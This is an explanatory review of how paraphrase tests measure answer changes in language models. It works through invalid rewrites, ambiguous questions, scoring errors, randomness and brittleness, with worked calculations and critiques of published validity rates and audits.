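# How much measured paraphrase inconsistency in language models is real once invalid and ambiguous rewrites are removed

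## What is an answer change under rewording, and what can cause one?

A large language model is a program that continues a given text with likely words, and most people use one as a chatbot. Researchers compare these models on benchmarks, which are fixed lists of questions, usually with known answers. A benchmark normally includes one wording of each question, but users word the same question in many ways. A benchmark score is therefore a good guide to how well a model answers users only if its answers mostly stay the same when the wording changes.

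To test whether a model's answers hold when a question is reworded, researchers put each question to the model in several wordings and compare the results. A reworded question is called a rewrite, or paraphrase. An answer change, which many papers call a flip, occurs when the model answers the original and a rewrite differently. Researchers often cite the number of answer changes as a measure of how unreliable a model is, but that number includes every case where two results differ, and the wording is only one possible cause.

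### How a paraphrase test works

The rewrites used to test a language model now usually come from another language model. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, asked a model for five paraphrases of each benchmark question that kept the meaning and avoided negations. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave their writing model one hint at a time, such as to reorder the clauses or to adopt a casual or polite tone. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, allowed larger changes, such as setting an arithmetic problem in the working life of a chef or a farmer, or recasting it as a list of program variables. Another kind of test rewords only the instruction that accompanies the question. Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, produced on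 average more than 200 versions of the instruction for each task.

A model that writes paraphrases sometimes changes the meaning along with the words, so careful studies filter its output. Faghih and colleagues kept a rewrite only if the words it shared with the original made up less than 80% of the shorter question. They then used one language model as an LLM judge to decide, yes or no, whether the two questions had the same meaning, and another to check that each question followed logically from the other. *The Wording Effect* instead checks whether a reader who never saw the original would reach the same answer from the rewrite alone. A rewrite can pass this check even if its meaning has changed. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "What is the largest city in France?" have different meanings, but the answer to both is Paris.

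The studies also differ in how much human checking they used. An annotator in Mizrahi's group read every rewritten instruction. Faghih and colleagues had five annotators judge about 1,250 pairs of questions. Thakur and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their filter or their marking with human judgment.

Next, the tester sends every wording to the model being tested, usually with the temperature set to zero. Temperature controls how random the choice of each next word is. At zero, the model should always pick the most probable word.

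The tester then marks the replies. With an answer key, a program can look for an exact match, convert numbers to a standard form so that 0.25 and 1/4 count as equal, or pass the reply to an LLM judge. Metamorphic testing, a method from software engineering, needs no key because the tester compares two outputs with each other. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-4 had to decide whether one statement, that a man was performing, followed from another. GPT-4 answered that this could not be determined for one wording, but that the statement did follow for a paraphrase. If the paraphrase is sound, at least one of those answers is wrong, though the comparison doesn't show which.

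### What the tester counts

Suppose a test has five questions, each with four rewrites, and the model's results are these (the data are invented).

| Question | Original | Rewrite 1 | Rewrite 2 | Rewrite 3 | Rewrite 4 | Majority of rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | right | right | right | right | right | right |
| B | right | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |
| C | wrong | right | right | wrong | right | right |
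| D | right | right | right | wrong | right | right |
| E | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | wrong | wrong |

The accuracy difference is the average accuracy on the rewrites minus the accuracy on the original wordings. The model gets 3 of 5 originals and 12 of 20 rewrites right, which is 60% in both cases, so the difference is zero.

The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the result for the original wording differs from the majority result across rewrites. That happens on B and C, so the rate is 2 out of 5, or 40%.

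The any-change rate is the share of questions on which at least two wordings give different results. B, C, D and E qualify, so the rate is 80%. Faghih and colleagues call this the non-determinism rate, which is slightly misleading because a model with no randomness can also have a high rate.

Accuracy doesn't change here because B and D together lose four right answers under rewording, while C and E together gain four. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) separates right-to-wrong changes from wrong-to-right ones, and Thakur and colleagues base their measures on these two kinds of change. By their measures, 40% of the invented questions go from right to wrong on at least one rewrite (B and D), and 40% go from wrong to right (C and E). The model gets 20% of the questions right in every wording (its worst-case accuracy) and 100% right in at least one wording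 (its best-case accuracy).

One can also count pairs instead of questions. The answer changes in 8 of the 20 pairs of an original and a rewrite, with three changes each on B and C and one each on D and E. This is close to Cho and colleagues' failure rate, which is the number of violations divided by the number of tests.

Two conventions can shift these figures. The first is whether to include the original wording in the average and the majority vote. Faghih and colleagues include it, which makes no difference to the invented data but would break a tie if the rewrites split two against two. The second is whether to compare the answers themselves or only whether they are right. If a model answers question E with 14, then 17, then 20, and all three are wrong, only the first method counts any change. For mathematics, Faghih and colleagues calculate some of their measures both ways. For factual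 questions, they use a third mark, "not attempted", so a move from a wrong answer to no answer counts as a change even though accuracy stays the same.

### Five causes of an answer change

Thakur and colleagues illustrate an invalid rewrite with units of time. Changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" preserves a problem's meaning, but changing "8 days" to "72 hours" alters it, because eight days is 192 hours. A model that reasons correctly from each version will give two different, correct answers. A rewrite can also fail by garbling the question. A program that Cho and colleagues used to introduce misspellings changed "capital" to "apitpul" in a question about the capital of Chile, and the test still used the same expected answer.

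Sometimes an answer changes under a valid rewrite because the original question is ambiguous, meaning that it has two or more defensible readings or answers. Cho and colleagues asked models for the relation between Charles I and Charles II, for which "son" and "successor" are both good answers. A model may switch between them without making an error. Cho and colleagues classify this case as a failure of the step that compares outputs, since their program expected a single label. Both classifications are reasonable, but two audits that classify the same case differently will report different shares for each cause.

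A scoring error arises after the model has answered. If the key is "12" and the model answers one rewrite with "a dozen", a program that searches for "12" marks a right answer wrong. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attribute such errors to two common methods: rigid matching, as in this example, and log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options and ignores any written reply. Tests without a key can also mistake equivalent answers for different ones. Cho and colleagues compared free-text answers using a numerical similarity score, which did not treat "unknown" and other phrasings of the same answer as equal.

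An answer can also change by chance. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 52% and "no" 48%, and the program samples its answer from those probabilities, two runs of the same question will disagree about half the time. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) finds that small numerical disturbances have a significant effect on probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 and a negligible effect on those close to 0 or 1.

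Setting the temperature to zero reduces this run-to-run randomness but does not remove it. An appendix to *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) attributes the remainder to limits in how hardware handles decimal arithmetic. A tiny difference changes the choice of one word, which then affects later words. Willison (2025) quotes the company Thinking Machines Lab's more specific explanation that providers process requests in batches whose size varies with server load, so the same prompt can produce different outputs at different times. With some models, testers cannot choose the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let users set it, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) warn that a request that sets it can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5. A tester who asks each wording only once cannot tell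 whether chance or the wording changed the answer. Repeating the test helps separate the two, and Cho and colleagues ran every flagged test nine more times.

The remaining cause is brittleness, where wording alone changes the model's answer to a clear question, even though the rewrite is valid. Thakur and colleagues give a shopping problem in which apples are 3 dollars, oranges are 5 dollars, and a customer buys four apples and two oranges. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 22 dollars. It then failed on a clear rewrite that began with "Suppose" and asked what the total would come to, with every price and quantity unchanged.

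Brittleness has no test of its own. Investigators infer it by ruling out the other four causes, so any mistake in that process affects the estimate. They may count a sound answer as brittle if they overlook an invalid rewrite, or miss a real failure if they discard a valid one. *The Wording Effect* opens with an example that is hard to classify without the full text. The model Phi-4 solved a problem asking for the total thickness of four books, but when a rewrite split the problem into a series of smaller questions, it replied that it had insufficient information. Thakur and colleagues print that rewrite in shortened form, and the printed part contains none of the thicknesses. Phi-4 was brittle if the full version supplied them and right if it did not.

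### Where careful readers disagree

For some pairs, no amount of text settles whether the two wordings mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues treat "What's the tallest building?" and "What's the highest building?" as equivalent, and most readers would probably agree. A stricter reader could object that the highest building is the one at the greatest altitude, perhaps a hut near a mountain top. If a model named a skyscraper for the first wording and the hut for the second, most readers would call the model brittle, while the stricter reader would attribute the change to the difference in meaning between "tallest" and "highest".

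This kind of disagreement turns up whenever two people mark the same material. Mizrahi and colleagues gave 375 rewritten instructions to a second annotator and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.77 on one benchmark and 0.49 on another. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) attributes the false alarms in such tests to the ambiguity of language and describes them as hard to avoid. An estimate of brittleness therefore depends partly on who judged the rewrites and how strict they were.

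### Why the causes need separating

If an answer change comes from an invalid rewrite, an ambiguous question or a scoring error, the tester can improve the test by discarding the rewrite, dropping or clarifying the question, or correcting the scoring. A better model would not eliminate these changes, and training a model to avoid them could do harm. Cho and colleagues suggest that some false alarms matter less when the flagged cases only feed an automated process such as further training. That seems too lenient for a pair like "8 days" and "72 hours", where the training would reward a model for giving the same answer to two different problems.

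Brittleness calls for a better model. Run-to-run randomness doesn't fit neatly into either group. It is a problem for anyone who relies on the answer, but it isn't evidence about the effect of wording, so a test that measures that effect has to subtract it.

The surviving share is the part of the measured inconsistency that remains after invalid rewrites, ambiguous questions and scoring errors are removed. It can be a share of the answer changes or of a rate, and the invented data show how much the results can differ. Suppose a reader checks the eight answer changes and finds that the one on D and the one on E each came from an invalid rewrite. Six of the eight changes survive, or 75%. If those two rewrites are discarded and the rates recalculated, the any-change rate drops from 80% to 40%, so half of it survives. The mismatch rate stays at 40%, so all of it survives. Because the same correction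 can give a surviving share of 75%, 50% or 100%, every surviving share below is reported with its base, either the answer changes or a named rate.

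## Why can a test set of mostly valid rewrites still produce many false answer changes?

A few invalid rewrites can account for many of the answer changes in a test, because a good model should often change its answer when a rewrite changes the question's meaning and rarely otherwise. Researchers who check their rewrites usually report a validity rate, the share of rewrites that kept the original question's meaning. If that rate is 95%, it follows that 95% of the answer changes are real only if the model changes its answer equally often on valid and invalid rewrites, and usually it doesn't.

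### The invalid share of answer changes

Let q be the share of rewrites that are invalid. Let a be the share of invalid rewrites on which the model's answer changes, and b the share of valid rewrites on which it changes. Out of all rewrites, a share qa are invalid and change the answer, and a share (1 − q)b are valid and change it. The measured change rate is the sum of the two, so the invalid share of all answer changes is

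qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

Suppose a test set has 2,000 rewrites, 100 of them (5%) invalid, and the model's answer changes on 40 of the invalid ones. These 40 are false answer changes because they come from invalid rewrites. If the answer also changes on 15% of the 1,900 valid rewrites, that adds 285 changes, and 40 of the 325 total (12%) are false. If it changes on only 3% of the valid rewrites, that adds 57 changes, and 40 of the 97 total (41%) are false.

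The rewrites are equally good in both cases. The false share more than triples because the second model has fewer real changes but the same 40 false ones. Similarly, a fairly accurate test for a rare disease gives many false alarms because true cases are so scarce that even a few errors make up a large part of the positive results. This table gives the false share for other values of q, with a kept at 40%.

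| Invalid rewrites (q) | False share if b = 15% | False share if b = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.5% | 3% |
| 2% | 5% | 21% |
| 5% | 12% | 41% |
| 15% | 32% | 70% |

The share of answer changes that are false equals the share of rewrites that are invalid only when a model changes its answer equally often on valid and invalid rewrites. Suppose 5% of rewrites are invalid and the model changes its answer on 40% of them. If it also changes its answer on about 2% of valid rewrites, half of all the changes are false. If it never changed its answer on valid rewrites, every change would be false, however few invalid rewrites the test contained.

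The 40% value for a is an assumption, and the true value depends partly on the kind of mistake in the rewrite. Asking for the largest city in France instead of the capital still gives Paris, while changing 8 days to 72 hours changes the result of almost any calculation. With b at 3% and q at 5%, the false share is 26% if a is 20%, and 58% if a is 80%.

The false share also depends on the model, at least when the tester marks every reply against the answer key for the original question. A weak model that got the original wrong will probably be marked wrong on the invalid rewrite too, which counts as no change. A model that answers everything correctly will be marked right on the original and wrong on every rewrite whose correct answer differs from the key. So as models improve, a tends to rise and b tends to fall, and both increase the false share.

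Brittleness causes only some of the changes that remain, because b in this formula covers every change on a valid rewrite, including those caused by chance, scoring errors and ambiguous questions. The 59% that remains in the second example is therefore an upper limit on the share of changes that brittleness caused.

### Several rewrites per question

Most tests use several rewrites of each question. Faghih and colleagues, for example, kept an average of 8.44 per question. If each of eight rewrites independently has a 5% chance of being invalid, the chance that all eight are valid is 0.95 to the eighth power, or 66%. About a third of the questions would then have at least one invalid rewrite, even though 95% of the rewrites are valid.

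This matters most for the any-change rate, because one changed answer is enough for a question to count. With b at 3%, each rewrite has a 4.85% chance of changing the answer (2% from invalid rewrites and 2.85% from valid ones). The any-change rate over eight rewrites is then 1 − (1 − 0.0485)⁸, or about 33%. If the tester discards the invalid rewrites, it falls to 1 − (1 − 0.0285)⁸, or about 21%, which is 63% of its original value. With b at 15%, discarding them lowers the rate only from 76% to 71%.

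Invalid rewrites alone would give a model with no brittleness an any-change rate of 15% on this test. Faghih and colleagues measured a rate of 15.05% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic problems. The match is a coincidence, since the 5% and the 40% are invented. Still, an any-change rate of 15% is weak evidence of brittleness until someone has checked the rewrites.

The mismatch rate is much harder to inflate in this way. An invalid rewrite affects it only by helping to change the majority answer. If rewrites are invalid independently of one another, at least five of the eight will be invalid for only about 1 question in 65,000. GPT-4.1's mismatch rate on GSM8K was 3.09%, far more than scattered invalid rewrites could produce.

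In real data, though, answer changes are not independent across rewrites of the same question. GPT-4.1's average accuracy across all wordings of the GSM8K questions was 4.3 points below its accuracy on the originals, so its result must have changed on at least 4.3% of the rewrites. If those changes had fallen on questions at random, the any-change rate would have been about 30%. The actual rate was half that, so the changes must have been concentrated in fewer questions.

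Invalid rewrites can also cluster on the same question. *SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tests models that translate questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. One of its examples, from the BIRD benchmark, asks for the number of active and closed "District Community Day Schools" in Alpine County. The paper prints ten rewrites of this question, and all ten ask about schools in general. The method of generating rewrites may be the cause. The prompt gives the writing model the SQL query and asks for questions that describe it, so one misreading of the query can affect the whole set.

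When all the rewrites of a question share a mistake, they distort the any-change rate less than the calculation above suggests, because ten invalid rewrites affect one question instead of several. They distort the mismatch rate more, because the invalid rewrites are the majority for that question.

### Same answer or same question

The value of q depends on what the checker counts as valid. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a rewrite if it keeps the expected answer and all the information needed to find it. Thakur and colleagues' filter applies a similar standard. Faghih and colleagues used a stricter one, having annotators judge whether the two questions "ask the exact same thing".

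The rewrite about France's largest city passes the first standard and fails the second. In a multiple-choice test, whether a rewrite passes the first standard can also depend on the options. Suppose a question asks which planet is the largest in the Solar System, with the options Mars, Venus, Jupiter and Mercury, and a rewrite asks which of these planets is a gas giant. The rewrite passes the first standard because the expected answer is still Jupiter. Without the options, Saturn would also be a correct answer, so the rewrite would fail both standards.

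The same problem is less obvious in database questions. In another example from *SPENCE*, the original question is about schools that opened under the Elementary School District, while a rewrite is about schools "with a DOC value of 52", which is the database's code for that district type. Both require the same SQL query and so have the same answer, but someone who had never seen the database could not tell that they are equivalent.

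A stricter standard raises q but lowers a, because many of the extra rewrites it rejects leave the expected answer unchanged. In the example of 2,000 rewrites with b at 3%, suppose an answer-based check rejects 100, while a strict check rejects the same 100 plus 200 whose meaning shifted without affecting the expected answer. The model's answer changes on 40 of the 100, as before, and on 6 of the 200, the same 3% as for valid rewrites. The strict standard triples q to 15% but lowers a from 40% to 15% (46 out of 300), so the false share rises only from 41% to 47%. Combining the strict q with the old a would give 70%, which is far too high.

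When testers reword the answers, the standard changes again, and each new wording must still identify its own option and no other. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?*, kept the questions unchanged and had a language model write five alternative wordings of every multiple-choice option. They then scored each option by the wording to which the tested model gave the highest probability. In their prompt, they ask for a short form of each option, such as "just the key noun or phrase". Shortening "water vapour" to "water" would be harmless if the other options were metals, but not if one of them were "liquid water".

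Janeiro and colleagues ran two automated checks on the new wordings. One removed duplicates, and the other removed any wording that also appeared under a different option. Neither compares meanings, so "water" would pass both. Each option's score comes from its most probable wording, so one invalid wording can determine which option is chosen. A question with four options and five new wordings per option has 20 new wordings. If 5% of the wordings were invalid, independently of each other, 64% of the questions would contain at least one invalid wording.

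### What the reported validity rates measure

The highest validity rate in this group is 99.8%, from Romanou and colleagues. Their main text presents it as the result for all the kinds of rewording they used, but according to their appendix, it comes from 2,400 questions with one of four word-level changes (typos, deleted function words, merged words and split words), none of which is a paraphrase in the ordinary sense. GPT-5, the LLM judge, found five failures. In some, the change had altered a phrase essential to the question's logic, such as "greater than", and in others a deleted "of" or "to" had left the relation between two quantities unclear.

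Even for those word-level changes, the figure may be too high. Three experts also labelled 35 questions for each combination of benchmark and change, and their labels matched the judge's in 94% of cases. Since the judge found almost nothing wrong, most of the remaining 6% must be questions the experts marked as altered and the judge passed. By the experts' labels, then, about 5% of the rewrites may be invalid, unless the agreement figure comes from a sample with a different mix of questions. If 40% of invalid rewrites (a) and 3% of valid ones (b) change the answer, raising the invalid share (q) from 0.2% to 5% raises the false share of answer changes from 3% to 41%.

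Romanou and colleagues used a different scale for the paraphrases, which GPT-4o wrote. Three annotators rated each one from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent), and about 98% of the ratings were 4 or 5. This is evidence of good quality, but it doesn't show what share of the paraphrases were valid. A fluent paraphrase with one small shift in meaning might well get a 4, even though that shift is enough to change an answer.

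The figures from Faghih and colleagues are rates of agreement between human annotators and the automatic filter, and they range from 92.4% to 98.0% across four benchmarks. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports 96.9% to 98.0% for three of the same benchmarks. This is probably not independent confirmation, because both papers have the same six authors, used five annotators, and list 460 pairs for SimpleQA (short factual questions), 232 for TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and 380 for GSM8K.

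The agreement rates for SimpleQA and TruthfulQA are also identical in the two papers. The GSM8K rate is 92.4% in the first paper and 97.7% in the second, but the first also gives about 97.7% for a stricter version of its filter. Most likely, the group annotated one set of pairs, and the second paper leaves out the 180 pairs from the MATH-500 benchmark. Neither paper states this, but counting the two as separate evidence would be unsafe.

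Agreement with a filter also differs from validity. *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* defines agreement as the share of pairs on which the human judgment matches the filter's final decision, so if a sample includes rejected pairs, correct rejections count towards agreement too. An agreement of 97.7% would mean that 97.7% of the rewrites were valid only if the filter had accepted every pair in the sample.

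The share of valid rewrites also depends on the model that writes them. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, had several models reword TruthfulQA questions and used DeepSeek-V3 to judge whether each rewrite kept the meaning. The share that passed was 64.7% for Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, and 98.7% for Qwen3-8B. It was 96.4% for DeepSeek-V3, but that figure deserves some caution because the model was judging its own rewrites.

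Qwen3-8B has a high validity rate because its rewrites change little. It scored 0.48 for diversity, compared with 0.93 for the most varied writer, and Yu and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models' rewrites as conservative or close to copies. A near-copy is unlikely to change the meaning, but it is also a mild test of the answering model, so b probably falls along with q. A very high validity rate therefore doesn't guarantee a low false share.

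Yu and colleagues trained the model that produced the most varied rewrites, and 87.5% of its rewrites passed. The second of its two training stages rewarded a rewrite only if DeepSeek-V3 judged the meaning unchanged and the rewrite led another model to a wrong answer. This rewards valid rewrites that expose brittleness, but also invalid rewrites that DeepSeek-V3 mistakenly accepts, so training may increase both.

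The results from Yu and colleagues also show that such oversights would distort a low failure rate more than a high one. They counted a failure only when the judge had accepted the rewrite. Among TruthfulQA questions that a model first answered correctly, one rewrite produced a wrong answer in 48.0% of cases for Qwen2.5-3B and in 6.2% for GPT-5. Suppose the judge had wrongly accepted an invalid rewrite for 2% of the questions, and 40% of those led to a wrong answer. These errors would account for 0.8 percentage points of each figure, which is less than 2% of Qwen2.5-3B's failures but 13% of GPT-5's.

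Two studies of database questions offer the closest comparison between standards, because both made their rewrites from the SQL query and the database's structure and used the Spider benchmark. In the earlier study, *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) measured similarity with Sentence-BERT, which turns sentences into lists of numbers so that related sentences get similar lists. After an expert reading of examples, they set the threshold for a reliable rewrite at 0.6, and more than 98% of the rewrites scored above it.

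In the later study, *SPENCE*, human annotators read 300 pairs from Spider and labelled each rewrite as equivalent, partially equivalent (it shifts or omits a significant part of the meaning) or not equivalent. They judged just over 85% equivalent. These rewrites had already passed the same general kind of similarity threshold, so the annotators judged that up to 15% of the rewrites that passed did not fully keep the original meaning. The two studies used different writing models and similarity programs, which may explain part of the gap between 98% and 85%.

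A similarity score can miss rewrites that change what a question asks for. *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* treats two questions as equivalent although the first asks for each continent's ID, name and number of countries, and the second asks only for the distribution of countries across continents. The topic is the same, but a model can answer the second question without returning the IDs. The scoring program compares the output with that of the original query, so it would mark a sensible answer wrong.

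One of the failures shown in *SPENCE* has the same cause. The original question asks for the distinct countries that singers over 20 come from. Three rewrites keep that request, and the tested model answered them with a query that could list a country twice, which is a real error. The fourth asks how many unique countries the singers come from, and the model correctly counted the countries. Four rewrites are too few to estimate a rate, but the example shows how a correct answer can be listed as an error.

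Whether 98% or 85% of the rewrites are valid makes a large difference to the results. In the earlier study, the open model Llama 3.3 70B scored 77.1% on the original questions and 66.9% on the rewrites, a drop of 10.2 points. If 15% of the rewrites were invalid and the model's answers to 40% of those were marked correct, its accuracy on the valid ones would be 71.6%, and the drop would shrink to 5.5 points. If only 2% were invalid, with the same 40% marked correct, the drop would be 9.7 points.

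Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth suggest their own correction, which adjusts the accuracy on rewrites up or down by a fraction 1 − CS of itself, where CS is a confidence score from 0 to 1 for how closely the rewrites match the originals. They first define CS as a human rating, then explore using the similarity score instead. The average similarity on Spider was 0.81, which would put Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy between 54.2% and 79.6%. That range includes the original accuracy of 77.1%, so by this correction the rewording might have had no effect. But a similarity of 0.81 doesn't mean that 19% of the rewrites are invalid, so the range is probably much too wide.

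*SPENCE* gives a better argument that some of the drop is real. Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues ranked the rewrites of each question by how much their sentence structure differed from the original, and accuracy on Spider fell steadily as this distance grew. Annotators who did not know the ranks found about the same share of equivalent rewrites at short, medium and long distances. If q is constant, invalid rewrites can't easily explain a drop that keeps growing. But the annotators checked only 100 pairs at each distance, so the margin of error is about ±7 points, and they could have missed a moderate rise in q.

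| Study | What it checked | Standard | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanou and colleagues | 2,400 questions with word-level changes | Same expected answer, no needed information lost | GPT-5 | 99.8% valid |
| Romanou and colleagues | Paraphrases by GPT-4o | Quality from 1 to 5 | Three annotators | About 98% of ratings 4 or 5 |
| Faghih and colleagues | About 1,250 pairs from four benchmarks | Asks exactly the same thing | Five annotators | 92.4–98.0% agreement with the filter |
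| Yu and colleagues | TruthfulQA rewrites by six models | Same meaning | DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7–98.7% valid |
| *SPENCE* | 300 pairs of database questions | Equivalent, on a scale of three labels | Human annotators | Over 85% valid |
| *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* | Rewrites of database questions | Similarity above 0.6 | Sentence-BERT | Over 98% valid |

All of these checks look at rewrites whether or not the answer changed, which is an inefficient way to find false answer changes. If q is 5%, a is 40% and b is 3%, a random sample of 300 rewrites contains about 15 invalid ones, of which about 6 changed the answer. A random sample of 300 answer changes from the same test contains about 124 false ones. Someone who reads the second sample can estimate the share of answer changes that are false without knowing q, a or b.

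## What do people find when they read the flagged answer changes by hand?

Cho and colleagues (2025) read nearly a thousand flagged cases by hand and judged about 62% of them to be real faults. The other 38% were false positives, in which the test failed but the model's output was not at fault. But the tests covered much more than paraphrases, and the way the sample was chosen makes the 62% easy to misuse.

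### How metamorphic tests flag a case

Metamorphic testing dates from 1998 and uses rules called metamorphic relations. Each relation describes a change to the input and its expected effect on the output. For a program that squares numbers, one relation is that changing x to −x should not change the result. If the program returns 9 for 3 and 8 for −3, it has a fault.

A tester can negate a number exactly, turning 3 into −3, so a relation based on negation never gives a false positive. Relations for language are less precise. For example, "Replace keywords with unrelated terms" doesn't specify which words are keywords or what counts as unrelated, so a test can fail because the tester's program applied the relation badly.

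Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from 44 earlier papers and implemented 36 of them. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2 (a smaller open model) on four tasks: answering a question from a passage, deciding whether one statement follows from another, rating how positive a text is, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. They changed only the text, not the instruction. Some changes were simple edits, such as swapping letters or adding a sentence. Hermes 2 wrote the paraphrases and made the other complex changes, and the researchers did not formally validate its rewrites.

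The average failure rate was 18% in about 560,000 tests. It ranged from 0% to 80% across the relations, from 12% (question answering) to 32% (naming relations) across tasks, and from 14% (GPT-4) to 21% (Hermes 2) across models.

Most relations require the model's answer to stay the same, but some require it to change, so an unchanged answer is a failure. Three of these relations remove keywords, add a negation or replace a word with its opposite. Based on the published rates, these three produced about 19,400 of the 99,000 failures, or about a fifth.

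### What the readers decided

For the audit, Cho and colleagues randomly sampled three failures from each combination of model, task and relation. Three of the authors divided the cases among themselves and read them with the differences highlighted. They report no measure of agreement between readers. They judged 62% of the cases to be real faults, which comes to about 600 real faults and 370 false positives. The proportions were similar for the three models.

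*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), which describes the testing program, gives an example of a real fault. A passage stated that the area in which a glacier forms is called a cirque, and the question asked what geological features glaciers form. GPT-4o first answered "unknown", then answered "cirque" after the program added some spaces. Cho and colleagues consider "unknown" correct because the passage describes a cirque as the place where a glacier forms, not as something it makes. A geologist might prefer "cirque", since glaciers do carve cirques. Extra spaces are no reason to change an answer, so a reader can identify the fault without deciding which answer is right.

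Faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false positives. Some changed the text too much for the answer to stay the same. Others changed it too little in tests that expected a different answer. This second fault can't occur with paraphrases, because those tests expect the same answer.

Most of the other false positives came from comparing the outputs. In question answering, 31% of the false positives were pairs of replies that both meant "unknown" in different words. In naming relations, 24% arose because the model gave two different but correct labels. No such errors occurred in deciding whether a statement follows, because the model had only three possible answers and the program could compare them exactly. The relation itself made no sense for the text in only one audited case, and a small remaining category included empty replies.

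The share of false positives varied from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task. Some of this variation probably reflects real differences between the tasks. But each combination of relation and task had at most nine cases, three from each model. Even if 38% of failures were false positives in every combination, about 1 in 74 groups of nine would contain none by chance, and the study had 108 such groups.

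Cho and colleagues call their false positive rate comparable to those of 15 earlier studies that used metamorphic tests on language software, which seems generous. Only four of the 15 report a rate as high as 38%, even at the top of their range, and three of those four concern machine translation.

The size of the audit is also uncertain. The 2025 study reports 967 cases in its results section but 937 in its introduction, and the *LLMORPH* paper and *From Untestable to Testable* also give 937. The figure of 967 fits the sampling plan better. Taking three failures from each of the 108 groups for each of three models makes 972, and the total is lower only if some group had fewer than three failures for a model. This was probably rare, because only two relations had failure rates that round to zero, and each applied to a single task. If neither had produced any failures, the total would still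 be 954. The 937 may come from an earlier version of the study, since a conference abstract by Cho and colleagues mentions 38 relations and four models. The difference is too small to affect the 62%.

### Why 18% times 62% is not a corrected rate

The rate at which the models truly failed can't be found by multiplying the 18% failure rate by the 62% of audited failures that were real, which would give 11%. The audit took three cases from each combination, whether that combination had produced ten failures or a thousand, so the audited cases don't represent all the failures in proportion.

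The 62% counts every audited case equally, even though the cases represent very different numbers of failures. Removing keywords, for example, produced about 9,100 failures, and the audit included at most 36 of them, so each case stands for about 250 failures. Another relation holds that two statements that follow from the same text should not contradict each other. It produced no more than 15 failures, and up to nine of them could enter the audit.

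An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose two relations have 1,000 tests each, and the first produces 400 failures and the second 20. If 90% of the first relation's failures and 30% of the second's are real, auditors who check equal numbers of failures from each will find that 60% are real. The overall failure rate is 21%, and multiplying that by 60% gives an estimated real failure rate of 12.6%. The true rate is 18.3%, because 366 of the 2,000 tests are real failures. If the two relations' shares of real failures are swapped, the auditors will still find 60%, but the true rate will be 6.9%.

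The correct calculation weights each combination by its number of failures. If combination k has nₖ tests, a failure rate λₖ and a real share pₖ, the corrected rate is

Σ nₖλₖpₖ / Σ nₖ.

With about three cases per combination, each pₖ is too uncertain to use alone, so a good estimate would need a larger audit or a proportional sample. That estimate could be higher or lower than 62%. The task of deciding whether a statement follows had no comparison errors and made up about 34% of the failures but only 26% of the planned audit, which suggests that 62% is too low. The three relations where the answer should change made up a fifth of the failures but only a ninth of the planned audit. If false positives are common among them, 62% is too high.

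A correctly weighted rate would still omit faults the program didn't flag. For free-text answers, Cho and colleagues chose similarity thresholds that flagged 75% of the real faults in a preliminary sample, so they accepted missing about a quarter. The readers saw only flagged cases, so their audit can reveal false positives but not the faults the program missed.

### Results for paraphrases alone

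Four of the 36 relations are meant to reword a text without changing its content. Their failure rates are similar, and together they come to about 17%. The table adds a fifth relation, in which the program made no change.

| Change to the text | Tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 24,175 | 19% |
| Paraphrase | 23,262 | 17% |
| Translate into another language and back | 23,262 | 16% |
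| Switch between active and passive voice | 20,243 | 15% |
| None | 11,206 | 10% |

The audit's 62% may not hold for these four relations. They supplied at most 135 of the audited cases, and the plain paraphrase relation supplied at most 36. If 62% of those 36 were real, the margin of error would be about ±16 points. Cho and colleagues give three examples of relations with a high failure rate and few false positives, but none is a paraphrase. One inserts words, one swaps the two parties in a one-sided relationship, and one puts nouns and adjectives in capitals.

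The last row of the table matters most for brittleness. The models received exactly the same text twice, and 10% of the tests still failed. These failures must therefore come from chance, sometimes combined with a strict comparison of the outputs.

The 10% may be too high a baseline for paraphrases, because the mix of tasks differs. In question answering, the program could paraphrase the passage, the question or both, so one test became three. The same was true of the two statements in the inference task. The unchanged texts therefore include a larger proportion of the other two tasks, which have the highest failure rates. The baseline for paraphrases would be 10% if the failures on unchanged texts were spread evenly across the tasks, and about 5% if they all came from those other two. Chance could thus account for roughly 5 to 10 of the 17 percentage points.

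Reading by hand doesn't remove cases where a model gives a right answer and then a wrong one to the same text, because a reader will correctly call that a fault. The 62% is the share of audited failures left after removing invalid changes and comparison errors. It still includes these cases, so the share caused by wording must be lower.

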